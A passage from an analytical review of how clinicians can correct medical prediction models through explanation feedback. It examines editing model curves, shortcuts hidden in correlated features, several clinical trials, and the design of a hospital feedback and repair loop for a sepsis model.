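The team used it on a pneumonia model trained on 14,199 patients. Predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The drop may have been noise, since very few patients were that old, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physician did not want to deny care to the very old on such weak evidence, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two extra errors among the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. The program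 also showed that the edit disproportionately affected women. The team used the same program to remove the effect of asthma.

A physician on the team also edited a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, trained on records of 26,564 patients. The curve for temperature had several small dips between 104 and 105.5 °F (about 40 to 41 °C). The physician removed them because a feverish child whose temperature fell within a dip might not trigger the model. The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many such readings are probably errors, preferring false alarms to missed cases.

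Real physicians made these judgements, though they belonged to the research team. The edits also show why accuracy on old records is a poor test of a correction. The sepsis model learned from past treatment decisions. If doctors used to wait before treating children in a certain temperature range, removing the resulting dip will look like a mistake when tested on the old data, even if it is sensible.

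Editing makes it easy to impose a wrong belief on the model. One data scientist worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted instead of letting the model learn from the data. The method also works only for models made of readable curves, so it cannot be used on a network that analyses X-rays.

### A shortcut recorded in two columns

Deleting a feature, penalising it and altering it in copied cases can all fail in the same way if another feature contains the same information.

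Take an invented model that estimates the probability of pneumonia from three yes-or-no columns: whether the patient has a fever, whether the radiographer used a portable scanner, and whether the radiographer took the X-ray at the bedside. Portable scanners are mostly for bedside use, so the last two columns agree for nearly every patient. Very ill patients tend to have their X-rays in bed, so both columns predict pneumonia in the training data, although neither says anything about the lungs. The model is

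$$\text{estimate}=0.10+0.20\times\text{fever}+a\times\text{portable}+b\times\text{bedside}$$

Where the two columns agree, the predictions depend only on the sum of *a* and *b*. Suppose a sum of 0.30 fits the data best. The penalty on large parameters then splits it equally, 0.15 each, because that minimises the sum of their squares.

A clinician now marks the portable scanner as irrelevant. In a linear model, the response to a small change in an input is simply the input's weight, so the penalty is proportional to *a*². With the sum fixed at 0.30, training minimises

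$$\lambda_1a^2+\lambda_2(a^2+b^2),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=0.30\times\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+2\lambda_2}$$

If *λ*₁ is eight times *λ*₂, *a* falls to 0.03 and *b* rises to 0.27. With a stronger penalty, almost all the weight moves to the bedside column. The table shows the result for a patient with a fever and a bedside X-ray from a portable scanner, scored relative to a patient with none of these three features.

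| | Before the correction | After a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Portable scanner | +0.15 | 0 |
| Bedside X-ray | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Estimated probability of pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The score that the clinician objected to is gone. The explanation may even look better to her, since she could read a bedside X-ray as a sign of severe illness. But the estimate is unchanged for every patient whose two columns agree. If the hospital starts X-raying all its ward patients in bed, both versions of the model will add 0.30 for patients with healthy lungs.

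CAIPI would give much the same result if its copies changed only the scanner column, as would deleting that column and retraining. Editing the model without retraining does slightly better. Setting *a* to zero lowers this patient's estimate to 0.45, but half of the shortcut remains.

The clinician has to mark both columns to remove the shortcut. The model must then rely on fever alone, so it will fit the old records less well, and its measured accuracy will fall because the correction worked.

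In the experiment by Ross and colleagues with coloured images, where two rules always gave the same answer, the network also switched to the other rule when the penalty blocked one. The researchers wanted it to use that second rule, but in a hospital the second rule may be another version of the shortcut, and a clinician may be unable to name it or outline it in an image.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

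When a dataset contains the same information several times, many models can be equally accurate while relying on different features. A hospital could therefore train several models and let clinicians choose the one that relies on the features they judge best.

Ross and colleagues describe a way to generate the candidates without knowing in advance which inputs are suspect. The program trains a model, finds the inputs that most affect its predictions, and marks them as irrelevant. It then trains a second model with the gradient penalty on those inputs, adds the second model's most influential inputs to the list, and repeats the process until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. On the digits with grey squares, one round restored accuracy to its ordinary level, but by the last round some predictions relied on the squares again.

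Some practitioners already do a simpler version of this. One data scientist interviewed by Wang and colleagues trained models with different settings and chose those that were accurate and had learned the expected trends.

*Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, 2024) uses a pathologist's grades to help choose among models that identify genetic subtypes of breast cancer from tissue images. The researchers first search for the settings that give the highest accuracy, then produce explanations from the best models. The pathologist grades each explanation from 0, if it misses the tissue entirely, to 5, if it fits relevant areas such as the carcinoma. The procedure keeps the model with the best grades, using measures such as accuracy only to break ties, then repeats the search over a narrower range of settings.

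The models were poor to begin with, identifying the subtype correctly in 33% to 43% of images in the classification experiments. Almost half of the images in the dataset showed one subtype, luminal A, so always answering "luminal A" would probably have been more accurate. An explanation that covers the carcinoma suggests that the model responds to the right tissue, but not that it can identify the subtype from that tissue. It would be safer to select for accuracy first and use explanations only to choose between models of similar and adequate accuracy.

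A sensible explanation is somewhat better evidence that a model is sound if nobody has trained the model to produce agreeable explanations. This is one advantage of choosing a model over correcting one. The advantage shrinks as the number of candidates grows, because with enough models some explanations will look right by chance.

### Accuracy gained and lost

The large gains on digits and clothing were measured on test images in which the shortcut no longer worked. When the test images come from the same source as the training images, any shortcut still works. In several experiments under these conditions, models with better explanations made worse predictions.

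Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) wanted to spare clinicians the work of marking images. One project they cite had to collect annotations on 3,000 chest X-rays. Their method, described in *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*, needs only one good heat map and one bad one. It adds a loss term that rewards the network when the highlighted content of each image resembles the good example and differs from the bad one.

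They tested it on chest X-rays that showed COVID-19, viral pneumonia, another lung opacity or no disease. A program chose the two examples by comparing heat maps with regions that radiologists had already marked. The share of the relevant area that the heat maps covered rose from 0.685 to 0.705. Accuracy fell from 95% to 91%, with 32 more errors on 800 test images, which is more than chance differences between test images would probably produce. The network recognised fewer cases of COVID-19 (85.5%, down from 92.5%) but slightly more normal X-rays.

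Hagos and colleagues suggest that the original network may have relied on marks, text and timestamps on the X-rays. If so, part of the lost accuracy would never have carried over to another hospital, as in the example with two columns. They also suggest that the two examples may have been poorly chosen. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities because its images came from the same database and carried the same kinds of marks. Using a single good example for all four categories may also have pushed together images the network needed to tell apart. Even the improvement in explanations is uncertain, since a heat map covering the whole image would get a perfect score on this measure.

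In *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists’ feedback*, Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023) trained a network on corrected labels, corrected heat maps, or both. They simulated the dermatologists' feedback using regions from a public dataset.

| | Labels only | Labels and heat maps | Heat maps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with marked regions (0 to 1) | 0.106 | 0.127 | 0.18 |
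| Melanomas recognised | 74% | 78% | 49% |
| Ordinary moles recognised | 75% | 59% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 64% | 76% |

Kadir and colleagues report that feedback on both improved the explanations while preserving classification accuracy. Their measure of accuracy was the share of lesions recognised, averaged across the three kinds, which stayed at 70%. But overall accuracy fell by 10 points because the network misclassified many more ordinary moles. A clinic might accept that in return for catching more melanomas, but it would need to be told. The explanations were still poor, with an overlap of 0.127.

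The downside may also depend on what the clinician marks. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared marking the relevant region of an image with marking the irrelevant one. It used pictures of clothing with small squares added, either in random corners or in a fixed corner for each kind of garment. The feedback came from the known positions of the garments and squares.

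| | No feedback | Relevant region marked | Irrelevant region marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with garment, random corners | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, random corners | 87.7% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Overlap with garment, fixed corners | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, fixed corners | 88.0% | 84.5% | 86.2% |

Marking the irrelevant region produced better explanations and reduced accuracy less. The researchers consider the explanations worth the loss of accuracy. That is hard to accept for a diagnosis unless the lost accuracy had depended on a shortcut, and here it probably had not. Each square covered 16 of 784 pixels, so a map that highlighted the whole picture would have an overlap of 0.04 with the square. Without feedback, the overlap was 0.05 and 0.04, so there is little evidence that the network was using the squares.

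Marking irrelevant regions may not have the same advantage in medicine either. A small square is easy to mark, but a shortcut such as low bone density appears throughout the X-ray, so a radiologist might find it easier to outline the pneumonia.

*Talking Back* (2025) proposes asking for a comparison instead. It builds on a system that challenges users when they give different labels to two similar cases. The user could then explain that the fever is why they labelled one patient as having pneumonia and not the other. They would not mention features that both patients share, such as a bedside X-ray. The paper warns that a program would lose this information if it split the answer into two separate explanations.

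Real feedback will be less consistent and accurate than simulated feedback, because clinicians will miss some irrelevant inputs, disagree about others and sometimes object to a score that is right. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the altered copies less weight when the corrections may be unreliable. This limits the harm from a mistaken objection but reduces the effect of a correct one by the same amount.

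## Trials in which health professionals steered a model

In most tests of these algorithms, the corrections came from a computer or from the researchers. In five experiments between 2022 and 2025, people with clinical training gave feedback that changed the model.

### Editing a diabetes model's training data

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 health professionals to improve a model that predicts diabetes. They were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees from a volunteer network at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, and 63 were under 30. The model was trained on a public dataset of eight measurements, such as glucose and blood pressure, from each of 768 Pima women. The researchers chose this dataset partly for its faults, including many implausible zeros. The original model classified 80% of the test patients correctly.

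Each participant saw one of three dashboards. The first showed the distribution and number of extreme values for each measurement in the training data, along with the data's overall quality. The second showed the model's global SHAP scores and simple rules that approximated its predictions. The third combined the two.

Participants could drop a measurement or set limits on it, and the program excluded patients outside those limits from the training data. They could also ask the program to fix problems such as outliers automatically. After each change, the program retrained the model and showed its new accuracy and explanations. The researchers gave participants 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible and asked them to finish on their best version.

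This is an indirect kind of explanation feedback. A nurse who thought insulin's score was too high could remove insulin altogether but could not tell the model to rely on it less.

| Dashboard | Participants who improved accuracy | Manual changes that beat the original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 59.25% | 64% |
| Model only | 40% | 46% |
| Both | 88.8% | 75% |

Final accuracy was significantly higher in the group given both kinds of explanation than in the data-only group (p = 0.004) or the model-only group (p = 0.001). The data-only and model-only groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.102). The paper lists 25 participants in the data-only group, 27 in the model-only group and 18 in the combined group. But its figures of 59.25% and 40% correspond to 16 out of 27 and 10 out of 25, so the sizes of the first two groups were probably swapped somewhere in the paper.

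The paper shows the size of the gains only in a box plot, without giving averages. A participant who got one more test patient right would count as having improved the model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which reuses this study to test whether AI models can stand in for human participants, warns that rankings of explanations can be fragile when groups' averages are close or the explanations overlap, as they did here.

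Participants also tried to maximise accuracy on the test patients, so those patients no longer provided an independent test. Suppose the test set had 154 patients, a fifth of the total, and each useless change to the training data randomly raised or lowered the number of correct predictions by about two. The best of five such changes would add a little over two correct predictions on average, or 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, without improving the model. All three groups could benefit from this kind of luck, so it casts more doubt on the gains than on the differences between groups.

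Dropouts could have affected those differences, however. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the tasks or the questionnaire. If they assigned people to the three dashboards in roughly equal numbers, the combined group lost about 13 of its 31 members and the other groups lost about five each. Participants also rated the combined dashboard as more work. Those who finished using it may have been unusually motivated or good with computers, which could explain part of their success.

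In separate interviews with 30 health professionals, 16 said that global explanations of the model were insufficient by themselves and hard to act on. They generally relied on their own knowledge of which measurements mattered. One ranked glucose first and said that some specialists would consider insulin important but nurses would not. Another saw the accuracy rise after a change but could not tell why from the explanations.

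This is understandable, because a global score for insulin shows how much the model relies on insulin but not whether many of the insulin readings are missing. A chart of the readings shows any gaps and suggests what to do about them. The result is weaker evidence about local scores, which the dashboards did not include and which 11 of the 30 interviewees wanted. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much participants would have achieved by trial and error.

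### Manual changes and automatic cleaning

The same team compared manual changes with automatic ones in a second experiment. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees saw the combined dashboard for a model trained on the same kind of diabetes data. Half could drop measurements and set limits by hand, while the other half could only choose which problems the program should correct automatically. Both groups had ten minutes.

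In the manual group, 84% of participants improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the automatic group. With 37 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but final accuracy was also higher in the manual group, and that difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Manual changes beat the original accuracy 71% of the time, compared with 51% for automatic ones. The groups retrained the model about equally often, so the manual group's better results were not due to more attempts.

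People with clinical knowledge may therefore improve a small, flawed dataset more than standard cleaning software does. But the researchers again judged participants by the same accuracy figure the participants were trying to raise. Some manual changes made the model worse, and several participants worried about damaging medical data. Trust did not change significantly in either group, even though the manual group ended up with better models. Both groups saw the same explanations, so the experiment does not show whether the explanations contributed to the result.

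*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes the software and mentions three studies with 174 health professionals. That total equals the 70 and 30 people in the original studies plus the 74 in the follow-up, so these are probably the same studies. The paper reports that more experienced professionals were more confident and effective when making manual changes, but gives no figures.

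### Striking out features after reading SHAP scores

Clinicians responded more directly to importance scores in *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used MIMIC-III, a public database of 58,976 intensive-care admissions, to look for patients whose diseases were missing from their hospital diagnosis codes. Their classifiers received 17 measurements, such as heart rate, and the symptoms and signs that language software extracted from discharge summaries.

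For each of four diseases, three clinicians agreed on the correct diagnosis for about 100 training records. The program trained a classifier on these records and listed the features with the largest SHAP scores. The clinicians then judged whether each listed feature was relevant to the disease. The program deleted the irrelevant ones and retrained the classifier. This cycle repeated until the classifier's performance stabilized, usually within three rounds.

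The table compares the F1 scores of the resulting classifiers and the alternatives on about 100 test records per disease. The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most patients with the disease and raises few false alarms.

| Disease | Diagnosis codes | Measurements only | Best result with other text software | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | 0.814 | 0.719 | 0.881 | 0.901 |
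| Lung cancer | 0.828 | 0.787 | 0.865 | 0.859 |
| Wasting due to cancer | 0.650 | 0.838 | 0.348 | 0.862 |
| Kidney disease due to lupus | 0.855 | 0.785 | 0.919 | 0.959 |

The full system beat the diagnosis codes for every disease. The researchers also applied it to all 29,339 admissions in the test half of the database, and clinicians checked a sample of the patients it flagged. The researchers estimate that it found 111 admissions of patients with ovarian cancer, while the codes found 36. That would help anyone recruiting patients for a trial.

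But the researchers did not isolate the effect of striking out features, which would have required a classifier that kept the rejected features but used the same text software and labels. Zhang and colleagues say that clinicians' involvement improved accuracy, but the new labels or the extracted symptoms could account for the whole gain. The comparison also makes diagnosis codes look worse than they would on ordinary records. The researchers drew half of the test records from cases where an early classifier disagreed with the codes, so coding errors were probably much more common in the sample than in the database as a whole.

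The researchers kept all of each patient's admissions in the same half of the data, either training or test, so the classifiers could not score well merely by recognising patients from the training half.

### Blacking out parts of an X-ray

In *IMIL* (Rao, Fisher and colleagues, 2024), radiology residents corrected an image model for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The model was trained on 530 X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on another 132. After 70 of the 100 planned passes through the training images, the program stopped and selected the 20 images on which the model was most confidently wrong.

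A resident saw each image with its heat map, the model's prediction and the correct label. The program divided the image into 16 squares, and the resident selected those that the model should use. The program blacked out the rest, replaced the original with the altered image and completed the training. Three residents at Stanford each did this for a separate copy of the model in less than half an hour.

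| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4% | 0.832 |
| Resident 1 | 84.6% | 0.857 |
| Resident 2 | 83.5% | 0.853 |
| Resident 3 | 82.4% | 0.858 |
| Random squares blacked out | 79.7% | 0.817 |
| Pairs of images blended | 83.4% | 0.878 |

All three residents' models did better than the ordinary one, which is encouraging for such a small amount of work. But the gains were about three to six more correct answers on 132 test images. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, including random variation between training runs of the same network.

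MixUp, an automatic technique that blends pairs of images, worked about as well as the residents' corrections and needed no clinician. Its accuracy was within about a point of that achieved with each resident's corrections, and its AUC was the highest. A hospital with these results would have little reason to pay radiologists for corrections before trying MixUp, which is free, although it might be possible to combine the two.

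Rao and colleagues compare the residents' corrections with blacking out random squares, which slightly lowered accuracy. The residents' choices may explain the difference, but the random squares also had a different size, and the program applied them throughout training instead of to 20 selected images near the end. A closer comparison would black out random squares in the same 20 images at the same point in training. Another would remove those images, because a network's most confident errors may include X-rays with the wrong label.

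The procedure also suits missed cases better than false alarms. A resident can select the diseased part of the lung if the model has missed tuberculosis. After a false alarm there is no diseased part to select, so the resident has to decide which healthy areas best show that the patient is well.

### Outlining where the model should look

*MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative comparison. It describes a system that lets physicians correct models designed to detect several findings in the same image. Such models often do badly on rare findings and confuse findings that tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues call both problems bias, but they do not mean unfair treatment of particular groups of patients.

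A physician looks at the model's Grad-CAM heat maps and draws an outline around the area that should have mattered for a finding. The system then continues training the model with a loss that has two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+w\times\text{average of }(H-R)^2$$

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. In the second, *H* is the brightness of the heat map at each point, and *R* is 1 inside the physician's outline and 0 outside it. The weight *w* depends on how common the finding is. A point on the collarbone, outside the outline, with a brightness of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum before averaging, as does a point inside the outline with a brightness of 0.1.

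Training therefore pushes the model away from the wrong area and towards the right one, whereas the gradient penalty described earlier only discourages the use of marked inputs. But a map that is bright at one informative spot and dark elsewhere in the outline still incurs a penalty, so a loosely drawn outline may train the model to respond to tissue unrelated to the finding.

The system saves physicians time by ranking the images they should review. They can choose between three rankings:

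- **Prediction:** images on which the model's prediction is furthest from the correct answer or least certain.
- **Heat map:** images ordered by how concentrated or spread out the model's attention is.
- **Co-occurrence:** findings that often appear with others and are therefore easy to confuse.

The published formula for the co-occurrence ranking uses only how often findings appear together in the whole dataset. It gives every image of a particular finding the same score, so it could help a physician choose which finding to review but not which image to review first.

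Shi and colleagues tested the outlines on about a tenth of ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Physicians outlined the relevant areas on 100 images, chosen with a focus on pleural thickening, a rare finding in the lining of the lung. The researchers then trained the model further on these images, once with the labels alone and once with the labels and outlines.

| | Before | Labels only | Labels and outlines |
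|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.675 |
| Precision | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| Sensitivity | 0.306 | 0.320 | 0.375 |

The outlines improved every measure, while more training on the labels hardly helped. This is the best evidence in these trials that feedback on the areas a model relies on can improve its predictions beyond what it learns from the same cases' labels. The model still performed poorly. Its precision was 0.160, so about five out of six of its alarms were false, and it missed more than 60% of the cases.

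Physicians reviewed images from the validation and test sets when they chose the 100 examples, and the paper does not say whether the researchers removed those examples before measuring the final results. If they did not, the model was tested on some images it had already trained on. Both versions would have had this advantage, but the one with outlines might have gained more from it. The researchers report only one result for each version, so it is hard to know how much the figures would vary if they repeated the training.

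The amount and focus of the feedback seemed to matter. When the outlined images focused on pleural thickening, the AUC was 0.620 with 50 images and 0.675 with 100. When the images were chosen at random, it was 0.610 with 50 and 0.631 with 100. Fifty outlined images made almost no difference, and outlining even that many may be more than a busy radiologist would want to do.

### Ear specialists and engineers

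Shi and colleagues also asked six ear, nose and throat specialists, each paired with an engineer, to use the system. The model classified 3,084 endoscopic photographs of ears. The specialists worked on one rare label, whose images included foreign objects such as a hair. Each outlined 18 to 49 findings and retrained the model three to five times.

The specialists rated the system's handling of rare findings higher than the engineers did, with averages of 5.67 and 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7. Several specialists noticed that the heat maps had moved closer to the right areas. Two engineers pointed out that the model's performance figures had hardly changed, and one of them attributed this to the small number of outlines.

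Both groups may have been right. The system trains the model to match its heat maps to the outlines, so the maps should improve even if the predictions stay the same. A specialist who judges the system by its maps could easily overestimate how much she has improved the diagnosis. Shi and colleagues included engineers partly to guard against this.

Excluding retraining, the specialists spent 6 to 19 minutes on their corrections, or 21 to 23 seconds per outlined finding. The slowest specialist took longer than the quickest mainly because she outlined 49 findings and he outlined 18. The researchers suggest that he was quickest because he drew rough outlines with few points, while she drew precise ones, but the two differed by less than two seconds per finding.

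### Explanation feedback against labelling and cleaning

| Trial | Tested on unseen patients? | Compared with labelling or data cleaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024 | No, participants could see the test accuracy | No |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025 | No, participants tried to maximise the reported accuracy | Yes, with automatic cleaning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No |
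| Rao and colleagues | On 132 images not used in training | No, only with automatic changes to images |
| Shi and colleagues | Unclear | Yes, with labels for the same images |

For a hospital, the useful comparison is between different uses of the same amount of clinician time. Shi and colleagues compared versions with and without outlines on the same images, but did not equalise the time physicians spent. The labels were already in the dataset, so the version without outlines took none of the physicians' time. At the ear specialists' pace, outlining one finding on each of 100 images would take about 37 minutes. A radiologist who needed ten seconds per label could check about 220 labels in that time.

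Checking labels might be especially useful with ChestX-ray14, because software extracted its labels from radiologists' reports. A wrong label for a rare finding could seriously mislead the model, since it has few other examples to learn from. The experiment shows that outlines can help beyond what labels provide, but checking or adding labels might have helped more.

The follow-up by Bhattacharya and colleagues gave both groups the same amount of time, and manual changes did better than automatic cleaning. But the manual changes were also a form of data cleaning, and participants could make them without disputing any importance score. The experiment therefore supports giving clinicians control over the data more than it supports asking them to correct explanations.

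No trial tested its corrected model at a hospital that had not supplied training data. Removing a shortcut tends to lower accuracy on patients from the same source, so the gains in these trials probably came mainly from other changes, such as cleaner data or more varied images. To test whether clinicians can remove a shortcut, researchers would need patients for whom the shortcut no longer works. Ross and colleagues set up an equivalent test with grey squares.

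All five trials used existing records or images, and there seems to be no published trial in which clinicians corrected a model's explanations while using it to care for patients. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (April 2026) still presented such feedback as something designers could build into future systems.

The task would also be harder in clinical practice. The Stanford residents knew the correct diagnosis for every image they corrected, and the ear specialists could see which predictions were wrong. A doctor who objects to an explanation on the ward often won't know yet whether the prediction is right. She may correct a sound model because she has misjudged the patient, or leave a faulty one alone because its answer agrees with hers.

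## Designing a feedback loop for a hospital

No trial seems to have followed a clinician's objection from a working ward to a changed model and back to the ward. The evidence for designing such a loop therefore comes from experiments on its separate parts. A hypothetical complaint can show how those parts fit together.

The emergency doctor from the earlier case is now treating an 84-year-old woman with sepsis. The hospital's model puts the woman's risk of dying within thirty days at 12%, recommends an ordinary ward, and gives her age a score of +0.01. The doctor finds this odd, because the 78-year-old man's age scored +0.10, and thinks the model gives age too little weight in very old patients.

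### Recording the doctor's own judgement first

Before the screen shows the model's estimate, the doctor enters her own estimate of a 25% risk and her plan to send the patient to intensive care. Without this entry, nobody could tell later whether she had disagreed with the model from the start. If she had sent the patient to an ordinary ward instead, nobody could tell without the entry whether she had agreed with the model or deferred to its estimate.

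*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, shows how easily coincidental agreement with an AI can be confused with over-reliance on it. When physicians could see a wrong AI suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and physicians could not see its wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A hospital that logged only final decisions would count those 19 matches as over-reliance, although the physicians had never seen the advice.

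To save time, the hospital could require the entry for only a random one in five patients and give less weight to objections made without an entry.

### What physicians learn from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians correct for a faulty model by themselves as they see what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient recovered.

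The labels were wrong, because both groups responded identically to the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end of each experiment, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Highly sensitive | Lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
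|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels and kept believing them even after evidence from 60 patients contradicted them. They also thought the ineffective drug worked. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others.

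This is partly excusable. A typical physician gave the effective drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, recovery rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points by chance, so one physician could hardly prove the labels wrong. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible in those circumstances. Some physicians may also have rated how often treated patients recovered, which was 70%, instead of how much the drug improved recovery. That would explain the high ratings for the useless drug, but not the gap of about 20 points between the labels.

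Physicians who followed the labels also saw less of the evidence against the labels. In the second experiment, a typical physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison with the treated ones.

The experiments did not include explanations, so they don't show whether importance scores would have helped. They do suggest that the advice a doctor has been seeing affects whether she objects or stays silent, and that someone other than the doctor should compare predictions with outcomes. The emergency doctor may send eight patients like the 84-year-old to ordinary wards in a year. If their true risk is 24% instead of 12%, she will see about two deaths instead of one, and will have no reason to suspect the model.

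### Writing down the objection

The doctor's complaint goes into a short form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Own judgement before seeing the model's | 25% risk, intensive care |
| Feature | Age |
| Direction | Correct, age should raise the risk |
| Size | Too small, at 84 it should be at least the +0.10 given at 78 |
| Reason | Older patients are more likely to die of sepsis |

Most algorithms for using feedback would discard the size and the reason, but the form should keep both for the people who have to find the cause. The comment "Age should count for more" could lead engineers to raise the score for everyone, whereas a comparison between 84 and 78 shows them where to look.

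However, complaints are a biased sample, because doctors will mostly object when they dislike the recommendation. When they agree with it, bad reasons for it will go unreported. Each week, the hospital could ask for the same judgement on a few randomly chosen cases that nobody has complained about.

Asking for corrections may also lower people's trust in the model. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 crowd workers review 90 photographs in which a supposed AI had marked human faces. Some only said whether the marks were right, while others also corrected them and believed that the system learned from the corrections. The researchers had set the system's accuracy in advance to improve, stay level or decline over three rounds. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought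 it less accurate, even when it was improving. The researchers suspect that the effort of fixing errors made them easier to remember.

The effect may not carry over to importance scores. In a follow-up study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 144 crowd workers and 94 computer science students reviewed a program that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. The program displayed the five words that had contributed most to each answer, and one group in each experiment corrected that list. Making corrections did not significantly change their trust or their estimate of the program's accuracy. The researchers think people mind correcting a matter of opinion less than correcting a plain error. However, each text experiment was small enough that it could have missed a drop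 in trust as large as the one in 2020. The evidence on faces is also weaker now. The 2026 abstract says that corrections lowered trust in that task, but the expanded experiment it reports, with 107 participants, found no significant difference in trust.

All groups in the text experiments, including those who gave no feedback, thought the program had become more accurate over the three rounds, but its accuracy stayed at 80%. If a hospital asks its doctors whether the latest update has helped, they may therefore say yes even when accuracy has not changed.

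### Several reviewers

An emergency physician, a geriatrician and an intensive-care physician review the complaint separately. Each first reads the woman's record with the model's output hidden and says how her risk would differ if she were 78. They see the model's score only afterwards, so that it doesn't influence their opinions. They also vote before any discussion, to avoid influencing one another.

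Clinicians may well disagree about an importance score, as sleep experts from different institutions often do. The Shanghai specialists discussed the insulin system's scores until they agreed, which produces a usable rule but hides how much they disagreed at first. Neither example shows how often two clinicians would object to the same score, so a hospital should measure this on its own display before relying on votes.

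Simple agreement is a misleading measure here, because most scores will look fine to everyone. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 scores and each object to 10, but only three of those are the same. They agree on 86 scores, the three that both reject and the 83 that both accept. Two reviewers who each picked 10 scores at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

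$$\kappa=\frac{0.86-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.22$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 17 scores that at least one reviewer rejected, they agreed on three. If engineers changed the model after every objection from one reviewer, they would mostly be building in that person's opinion.

The emergency physician and the geriatrician agree with the doctor about the woman's age. The intensive-care physician disagrees because, in her experience, patients over 80 with sepsis do about as well as younger ones. A majority vote would discard her dissent, which is the best clue to what is going on because she sees only patients who have received intensive care.

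### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

The engineers first check whether the explanation method is faulty, which is one of the four possible causes of an odd score. They change the woman's age to 78 and run the model again. The estimate rises from 12% to 21%, so the score describes the model correctly. They then try every age from 60 to 95. The estimate climbs steadily, drops sharply at 80, and stays low.

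Until last year, the hospital sent every patient aged 80 or over with sepsis straight to intensive care, which roughly halved their risk of dying. The model learned from those years, so the survival rate it predicts for these patients reflects intensive care rather than any change in the biology of sepsis at 80. When the hospital introduced the model, it dropped the rule and began sending patients like the 84-year-old to ordinary wards on the basis of that predicted survival rate.

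The engineers can now compare predicted deaths with actual deaths across many patients, which no single doctor could do. Since the change, the hospital has sent 200 such patients to ordinary wards. The model predicted 24 deaths among them, but 48 died, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

The hospital should restore the old rule the same day, without waiting for a better model, and stop showing the model's recommendation for anyone aged 80 or over. The message on the screen has to explain why the recommendation is missing, because clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and her colleagues seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient was well.

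The team decides to change what the model predicts, from the risk of death under whatever care patients received to the risk of death on an ordinary ward. They train it only on patients who started on an ordinary ward, including patients over 80 from before the rule and half of the 200 from last year. The new estimate for the woman is 24%, up from 12%, and her score for age is +0.13, up from +0.01. Penalising the explanation would have made the age score look more plausible without changing the 12% estimate. If the model were additive, someone could have raised its curve for ages over 80 by hand.

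This repair could make the new model underestimate the risk for a very sick 50-year-old. Doctors have always sent many of the sickest younger patients to intensive care, so those who started on ordinary wards were healthier than average in ways that the record may not show. The tests have to cover this possible error.

### Testing the new model

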